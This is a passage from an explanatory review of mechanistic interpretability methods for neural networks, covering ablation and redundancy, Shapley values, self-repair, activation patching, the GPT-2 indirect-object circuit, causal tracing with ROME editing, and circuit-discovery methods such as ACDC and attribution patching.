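Testing every combination of removed parts would detect redundancy among them. Each part is either intact or removed, so a network with n parts needs 2ⁿ runs per input, including one with the network intact. Three parts need 8 runs, and the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would need about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing all pairs of heads takes only 10,296 runs per input, but it misses redundancy among three or more heads.

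The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, summarises all the combinations in one number per part. Start with every part removed, restore them one at a time in a random order, and record how much each restoration improves performance. The Shapley value of a part is its average improvement over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(parts before i, and i) − v(parts before i)],

where the sum runs over the n! orders and v is the performance with only those parts intact. In the example, the behaviour always returns with the second part restored. Each part comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

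This score is fairer than zero, but it doesn't show that the parts are redundant. Three parts that each independently added a third of the performance would also score one third each, even though removing any one of them would visibly reduce performance. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to look at the results for separate combinations of parts.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual definition of cause behind these experiments, under which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. In *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, so the breakage depends on neither throw. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller expects ablation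 to find the component in Suzy's role but not the backup in Billy's. This seems to hold only if the backup is incomplete, because with a perfect backup, removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged.

Mueller recommends testing on more varied inputs, searching over sets of components, and activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. Mueller also points out that no one had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them has at least a small effect.

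*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models that read both images and text answer when the image conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, the study removed a group of 21 heads that promote the answer from general knowledge. In 85.5 per cent of the examples where removing the group changed the answer, no single head's removal changed it. But removing a single head still reduced the logit margin of the answer from general knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7. PaliGemma 3B was much less redundant, and one head accounted for 60 per cent of the group's effect.

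*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines *induction heads*, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Mean ablation of the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a larger group of heads destroyed 97.1 per cent, while removing the same number of heads from outside the group destroyed 2.9 per cent. But the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the result gives little information about where the ability is located.

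### Causes of causes

Mueller also argues that counterfactual dependence is not *transitive*. If B depends on A and C depends on B, C need not depend on A. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

Removing a component from a network can therefore leave the output unchanged even when an important component depends on it. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but none of the components that produced this feature, because the study kept only components with a large effect on the output. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature itself, and found a chain from detectors of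 particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

Measuring every local effect brings in many components that have little to do with the behaviour, such as features for citations in this case. Mueller therefore suggests keeping some local causes and using varied data to filter out those that matter only for a narrow set of inputs.

### A test of brain-lesion methods

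Neuroscientists have long inferred what brain regions do from the effects of injuries, usually considering one region at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested this approach on a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and each connection alone, then removed many combinations, using 1,000 random orders to estimate Shapley values.

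Removing neuron 0 alone had almost no effect on the score. But one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, was the most damaging to cut. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it and the loop inhibits it, so without the loop it becomes overactive and the player stops acting. Cutting the excitatory connection as well restores the score. Removing the whole neuron does little harm because it removes the excitation along with the loop that counters it. Neurologists have observed similar *paradoxical lesions* in animals and people, where a second injury reverses the effect of the first.

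Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, and the exciting connection had a large negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is debatable for neuron 0, because the otherwise intact network plays about as well without it. The Shapley value measures how much the neuron matters on average across networks that are also damaged in other ways. Single lesions did miss the interaction between the two connections, which appears only when both are cut. Fakhar and Hilgetag still had to examine the neurons' activity to explain that interaction, and they stress that a Shapley value does not show what a part computes.

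Researchers have also applied this method to stroke patients. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* estimates Shapley values for 150 brain areas. Researchers can't choose which areas a stroke damages, so they can use only the combinations of damage that occur.

### Compensation within a single run

In language models, unlike in the three-part example, removing one component often changes what the remaining ones do. Later layers receive a changed residual stream and compute different outputs from it within the same forward pass. The weights stay fixed, so the network isn't learning to adapt to the removal.

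In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ablating an attention layer in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's *direct effect*, its own contribution to the answer's logit, with its *total effect*, the change in that logit when everything downstream recomputes. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt later ones, but it was usually smaller.

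When layers in the middle of the network were ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feedforward layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer and now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such *self-repair* when they removed single heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

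Some of it is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. No later component could have responded, so the rescaling alone caused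 the increase.

The amount of compensation also depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in prompts like the one about Mary and John. They compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The 410-million-weight model compensated fully and ended 0.05 above its original logit difference, while the 12-billion-weight model lost 0.38.

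One reason is that the smaller model has stronger *copy-suppression* heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads are removed, these heads have less to suppress. They normally subtract about 1.1 from the logit difference in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest can recover much less this way. It still has backup heads, though. When Gupta and colleagues held selected backup heads at their original outputs, in a separate test with slightly more damage, the loss in the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.88. An ablation score therefore combines the damage with the repair, in proportions that differ between models. These proportions were measured on a single task.

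### Repair or release?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components were already active, not brought in as emergency replacements, and that ablation only makes their influence visible. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer.

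Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by a *dose* λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its original activation. At λ = −1 it has its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 downstream units contributed to the right answer. A unit that switched on only after a failure would show a flat line followed by a rise. They found that for 68 of the units the contribution was close to a straight line,

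contribution = b + γλ.

The slope γ was negative for 52 of these, so the unit also counteracts the neuron's signal in the intact network. The unit counteracts the signal less as the signal weakens, and at a low enough dose it may support the answer.

The dose also shows what is wrong with zero ablation. For the neuron with activations of 6 and 4, mean ablation is a dose of 0, but setting the neuron to zero on a true statement is a dose of −5, which reverses the signal at five times its normal strength. The dose in zero ablation differs between pairs of statements, and the experimenter does not choose it.

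This explanation is simpler than one in which components detect a failure and take over. But Ahmad and colleagues tested it mainly on one task, using units they had selected for weights that promote or suppress words related to truth. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Gupta and colleagues' results do not settle which explanation is correct, because their measure of backup rises both when a head adds more and when it subtracts less.

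### Finding the backups

Whatever the mechanism, researchers need a way to find these components without 2ⁿ runs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, begin with a set S of components already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each other component u twice, once from the intact network and once after removing S, and rank the components by

score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone.

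In the three-part example with S = {A}, the effect of removing B rises from 0 to 1. Gong and colleagues prove that some comparison of this kind is necessary to tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when removed, so no score based only on these measurements in the intact network can distinguish them.

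One test of the method used the known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When three important heads are removed, these backup heads limit the loss in logit difference to 0.28 out of an original 2.57. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when the test began with the wrong three heads, chosen so that removing them would do similar damage.

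The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the method depends on a good starting set. If any one of five parts were enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who removed one first would learn nothing about the other four. The score would rise only after the researcher had removed four.

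## Copying a state from one run into another: activation patching

Like ablation, *activation patching* replaces a component's output, but the replacement is the output the same component gave on a second input. The experimenter chooses this input to differ from the first in a known way. The rest of the network then recomputes, and any change in the answer comes from the effect of that difference on the patched component.

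Programmers had already used the idea to find bugs. Andreas Zeller (2002) compared a run that succeeded with one that failed, and copied variable values from one into the other. By narrowing down which variables he copied, he could isolate the ones that caused the failure. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues with making it popular to measure the causal effects of single neurons and attention heads in neural networks.

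### One sentence, three runs

GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. They measure success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To test one attention head, an experimenter needs three runs:

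1. In the *clean run*, the network processes the original sentence, and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the *corrupted run*, it processes "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so the logit difference is close to 0. Each name is a single token, so the positions in the two sentences line up.
3. In the *patched run*, the experimenter repeats one of these runs but overwrites the head's output with the one saved from the other run.

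The patch can go in either direction. *Denoising* puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run, and if the logit difference rises, that output was enough to restore some of the preference for Mary. *Noising* puts the head's corrupted output into the clean run, and if the logit difference falls, the clean output was needed to keep that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

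The choice of corrupted sentence matters too, because patching can only find components that respond differently to the two sentences. Most of what the network does with the example, such as recognising English or expecting a name, is the same in both runs, so patching doesn't detect it. The table adapts some of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the sentence above.

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What differs from the clean sentence | What a patch can reveal |
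|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is John, the second name instead of the first | Where the network holds the answer's identity or position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is John, still the first name | Where it holds the answer's identity |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names differ, and none is repeated | The above, and also the parts that detect a repeated name |

With either of the first two sentences, the corrupted run favours John about as strongly as the clean run favours Mary. A patch that only erased both names would bring the logit difference to 0, which could be mistaken for half a recovery.

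A successful patch also doesn't show that the patched component performed the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. But if the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, denoising the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps.

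### What each direction measures

The mathematics comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*. For example, an epidemiologist may want to know how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. In a network, the cause is the change in input and the mediator is the component.

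Write x for the clean input, x′ for the corrupted one, and M for the component. Y(x) is the logit difference on x, and Y(x, M(x′)) is the logit difference when the network runs on x but M has its value from x′. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*,

PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′),

and noising measures the *natural indirect effect*,

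NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)).

The two differ by an *interaction effect*, the portion of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of the other components:

NIE = PIE + INT, where INT = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′).

Suppose the output depends on M and one other component, B, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with clean M | Clean run with corrupted M | PIE | NIE | INT |
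|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Y = M OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the output needs both components, denoising M has no effect because B is still 0. If either component is enough, noising M has no effect because B is still 1. Single ablations miss redundant parts for the same reason. An experimenter who only denoises or only noises can therefore miss M.

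Authors disagree about which quantity to call "natural". Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it with everything else at its baseline value, which is the PIE above. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following earlier work by Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity "pure" and reserves "natural" for the other, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt this usage. Many papers on neural networks say only "indirect effect". Mueller and colleagues define it by changing a component in a normal run, as in noising, while a well-known study of factual recall, described below, defines it by denoising, so it is safest to check which run received the patch.

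### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave a detailed account of how GPT-2 small performs the task, from input to output, one of the first such accounts for a natural behaviour of a language model. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of the paper's sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

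They worked backwards from the output with *path patching*. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, but path patching changes only what one component passes to another chosen component. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. In the order in which the network runs, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record where it is. *Induction heads* find the same position by another route, with the help of *previous-token heads*.
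2. At the last word, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) pick up this information and make later heads pay less attention to John.
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its logit.

Unlike the name movers, two *negative name movers* lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight *backup name movers* compensated for most of the loss.

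The account also led to a successful prediction. If the network finds the answer by discounting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about John instead, it did so 0.4 per cent of the time.

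The circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when every other head was replaced by an average value. But Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, and concluded that the account was incomplete.

### The same heads, measured both ways

Vaidyanathan and colleagues returned to this circuit with 1,000 pairs of sentences. The corrupted sentence in each pair used three unrelated names. They patched every head in both directions. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from 0.

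| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of all 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. L9H6, a name mover, appears to help the task when measured by denoising but ranks 142nd by noising. Someone who relied on noising alone might conclude that it harms the task.

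This is partly because other heads compensate. In the intact network, corrupting the negative name mover L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, so the head normally lowers it. Once all three name movers have been corrupted, corrupting L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 0.27, so the head now raises it. The effect of the backup head L10H2 also grows, from 0.05 to 0.31. However, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly respond to the loss of the name movers, although their interaction effects are negative. A negative INT therefore suggests redundancy but doesn't show which components can replace each other.

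The induction head L5H5 has the opposite pattern, and denoising almost misses it. Its clean output indicates that the second name is the repeated one. In the corrupted sentence the second name is Bob, so later heads may well attend less to Bob, but this does not change the difference between Mary and John. Denoising ranks only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while noising ranks all nine in the top 26. Subtracting the interaction from the noising score to isolate what the component does "by itself" would therefore hide a large part of the circuit.

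### Why removing more heads can cost less

Researchers often patch many components at once, and the separate effects need not add up. For two components or groups, A and B,

effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT is the *cross-interaction* between them, the same difference that Gong and colleagues use to find backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Ablating one early feedforward layer lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The extra 0.216 is the cross-interaction, and it arises because each layer partly covers for the other.

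Cross-interaction can also be negative. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from the corrupted sentences, the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all the heads replaced for 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

Both results can hold because the logit difference can go below zero. The intact model favours Mary by a logit difference of about 3.6. Replacing all 144 heads stops any information about the names in the clean sentence from reaching the last word, because only attention heads move information between positions. The logit difference then ends up near 0, favouring neither Mary nor John. When only the circuit is replaced, the other 118 heads still process the original sentence and push the model towards John, to a logit difference of about −1.2.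 This is plausibly because John appears twice and Mary once, and nothing now discounts the repetition.

Whether the other heads favour John depends on whether the circuit is intact. With the circuit intact, replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. With the circuit already replaced, replacing them raises it by 1.08. The cross-interaction is the difference between these effects, −2.52, and the sum 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67 matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. The effect of replacing a group of heads thus depends on what else the experimenter has replaced, and can change sign.

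### When the interaction vanishes

The later layers read only the residual stream, z = M + B, where B now stands for everything that has bypassed the component. If their output is linear in z, say Y = 3z, then changing M has the same effect whatever B is, and the interaction is 0. The AND and OR examples are not linear. With M and B each 0 or 1, AND is max(0, z − 1), which is flat and then rises, and OR is min(1, z), which rises and then flattens. The interaction is positive when the slope increases with z, as in AND, and negative when it decreases, as in OR.

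In a real network z is a vector, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

INT = δ_M · H̄ · δ_B.

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and in its bypass between the two inputs, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation over the region that these changes span. The interaction is certain to vanish in either of two cases:

- The change of input leaves the component or its bypass as it was.
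- The effects of changing the component and changing the bypass simply add up, as they do when the later layers respond along a straight line.

Similar inputs therefore tend to produce small interactions. In a test of subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted sentence changed one word from singular to plural, denoising and noising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the two names swapped roles and 0.509 when the corrupted sentence had three new names. It was only 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium.

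Noising with closely matched sentences can still miss relevant components, though. Swapping the names keeps the interaction small, but both sentences repeat a name, so noising misses the parts that detect repetition and leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. Running both directions on more than one kind of corrupted sentence is a better safeguard, and for a single component the second direction takes only one more run.

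The result also affects how researchers test methods for finding circuits. These methods are hard to grade on a trained network because nobody knows the correct circuit. The Tracr compiler avoids this problem by turning a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, INT was zero for every component and every pair of inputs, to within 0.00001. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

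This is because Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with another that also differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. A trained network doesn't separate its variables this cleanly, so a method could do very well on compiled networks and still rank L9H9 twelfth in GPT-2.

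### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) probably made the most influential use of denoising in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, begins with a clean run on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the initial vectors of the words "Space Needle". They then repeated the corrupted run many times, each time restoring the clean state at one position and layer, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

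Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the contributions of feedforward layers at that token, they recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

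Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a second prompt to random noise because results with noise depend heavily on its strength. At a noise level only slightly lower than in the original study, the model can recover the right answer without patching.

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of a feedforward layer as a memory that converts a *key* vector k into a *value* vector Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed the key k* that the layer produces for "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts, and searched for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replaced W with

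Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the layer now returns the new value for the Space Needle. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small. The edits worked well and carried over to other wordings of the fact.

### Is the traced layer the best place to edit?

If tracing shows where a fact is, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They took 652 facts that the model knew, traced each one, and used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers. They scored each edit by

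rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 is a complete success.

The tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the edit success score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

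These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, for which the layer explained much less of the variation, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent. It did best when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

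Hase and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. First, a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute, even if the fact was not stored there. Second, tracing finds the states that carry a fact during a run, while an editor needs to know which weights can change the answer. The imaginary "Nobel Peace" network shows how much the two can differ, since restoring a late state brings back the results of all the earlier computation.

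One possible defence is a conjecture in Meng and colleagues' original paper that any of the middle feedforward layers could store a given fact equally well, in which case edits should succeed at many layers. Meng and colleagues support this with evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues doubt the conjecture and cite evidence that reordering does great damage. They accept that tracing helped to identify the type of component and the token to edit, but object to using it to pick the layer.

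This method is also unlikely to identify a precise layer. Causal tracing of feedforward layers usually restores several neighbouring layers together (ten in the version examined in the blog post *But is it really in Rome?*), while ROME edits just one.

### What later work found

A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behavior is located where the edit was made. Earlier work had found that adding a vector at 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, selected with a probe, made its answers more truthful and worked far better than editing 16 random heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads were often as good as the selected ones, which suggests that the earlier gap was mainly due to poor edits. Editing either set was nearly as effective as retraining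 the model's attention layers to be truthful, and so was editing any one of five heads among 24 picked at random.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case for locating a fact before editing it. They agree that choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often works no better than retraining the whole model. They instead looked for the feedforward layers that add a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, to the network's representation of the subject. They used probes to find the layers where an athlete's sport first becomes readable, and path patching for other facts, to find the layers that feed into the components that produce the answer.

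Edits to these layers held up better in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The original fact was less likely to return when Guo and colleagues asked about it in a multiple-choice format, or when they retrained the model on half of the facts they had changed and tested it on the rest. Their explanation is that tracing the output favours components that extract and format the answer. Editing those components can leave the fact in place, where another kind of question can still retrieve it. So the location of an edit can matter if researchers look for a particular step in the computation and judge the edit by more than the original prompt.

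Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that causal tracing is an unreliable guide to which layer to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The Space Needle gave a similar result, but these are only two examples. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of edits was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well at many layers with low tracing scores. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model that handles images and text, editing the traced layers worked slightly better than editing the last three layers on four measures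 out of five.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing layers from gradients instead of tracing. The gradients measure how sensitive the old and new answers are to small changes in the weights. Others still rely on tracing, including *Moir* (2026), in which the peak layer of Qwen3 moved from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also used tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but compared eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. This comparison takes more computing time than tracing alone, but it measures how well edits work in each range.

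## From single parts to circuits

Patching measures how much each component matters to a behaviour, but a list of important components doesn't show how they work together. Researchers therefore draw the network as a graph. The *nodes* are attention heads and feedforward layers, and an *edge* runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a small part of this graph. Finding one by hand is slow because even modest models have many edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410M in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

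### Patching one connection

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can patch a single edge. To patch the edge from u to v, the experimenter replaces u's clean output with its corrupted-run output in the copy of the sum that v reads, while all other components still receive the clean output.

*Path patching*, the method behind the indirect-object circuit, measures what a sender contributes through a chosen receiver:

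1. Run the clean and corrupted sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the clean sentence again with the sender's corrupted output, holding every other head at its clean output. Record what the receiver computes.
3. Run the clean sentence once more, give the receiver that recorded output, and let everything after it recompute.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops them from passing on the change by other routes, but freezing components can also stop backups from compensating. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured this effect on the indirect-object task in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026). When they corrupted the name movers as a group, the logit difference fell by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup name movers. When they repeated the test with sets of later heads held at their clean values, it fell by 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The second ranking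 fits the roles of these heads better, but it describes a network that, unlike the real one, cannot compensate.

### Pruning the graph with ACDC

ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, starts with the whole graph and removes edges one at a time:

1. Begin with a circuit C that contains every edge.
2. Choose an edge and send the corrupted activation along it.
3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities q with the intact network's probabilities p.
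4. If they differ by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the next edge, leaving the removed ones corrupted.

The usual measure of difference is the *KL divergence*, Σ p log(p/q), which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A higher threshold gives a smaller, less accurate circuit. For Pythia-410M, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a threshold of about 0.00025, which kept 4.3 per cent of the edges on a copying task. Moving one step up or down their scale of thresholds changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three.

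ACDC never reconsiders a removal, so when parts are redundant, the circuit it finds can depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose either of two edges, A and B, is enough for the behaviour. If ACDC tests A first, the behaviour persists without A, so ACDC removes it. B is now essential and stays. If ACDC tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but each includes only one of the network's two routes.

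### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the network for every edge it tests. *Attribution patching* is much cheaper because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each activation:

Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x) ≈ (M(x′) − M(x)) · ∂Y/∂M.

The first factor is the change in activation between the clean input x and the corrupted input x′, and the second is the gradient on the clean input. For the neuron whose activation h drops from 6 to 4, with an output of h − 5, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −2. The estimate is exact because the output is linear in h.

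The estimate fails when the output curves or flattens. Suppose Y = min(1, z), and patching lowers z from 2 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the output is flat at z = 2, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. *Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. At z = 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, the gradients are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives −1, the true effect. The version for edges is called EAP-IG, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, recommends it as the default.

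Better gradients do not solve redundancy, because they still estimate the effect of changing one edge while the rest stay clean. Even measuring each edge's effect exactly can produce a bad ranking. *MIB* includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, and scores each method by the chance that it ranks a true edge above a false one. Integrated gradients scored up to 0.81, plain attribution patching 0.73, random scores 0.44 and exact patching of each edge 0.28. The low score for exact patching may be partly because the researchers could only run the exact method on fewer examples, and partly because of interactions between edges.

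### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and feedforward layers often serve several functions at once, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built graphs from features instead. They trained a *replacement model*, in which sparsely active features replace the feedforward layers. For a given prompt, they added correction terms so that the replacement reproduced the original model's activations exactly. They also fixed the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and an *attribution graph* shows the largest of these effects.

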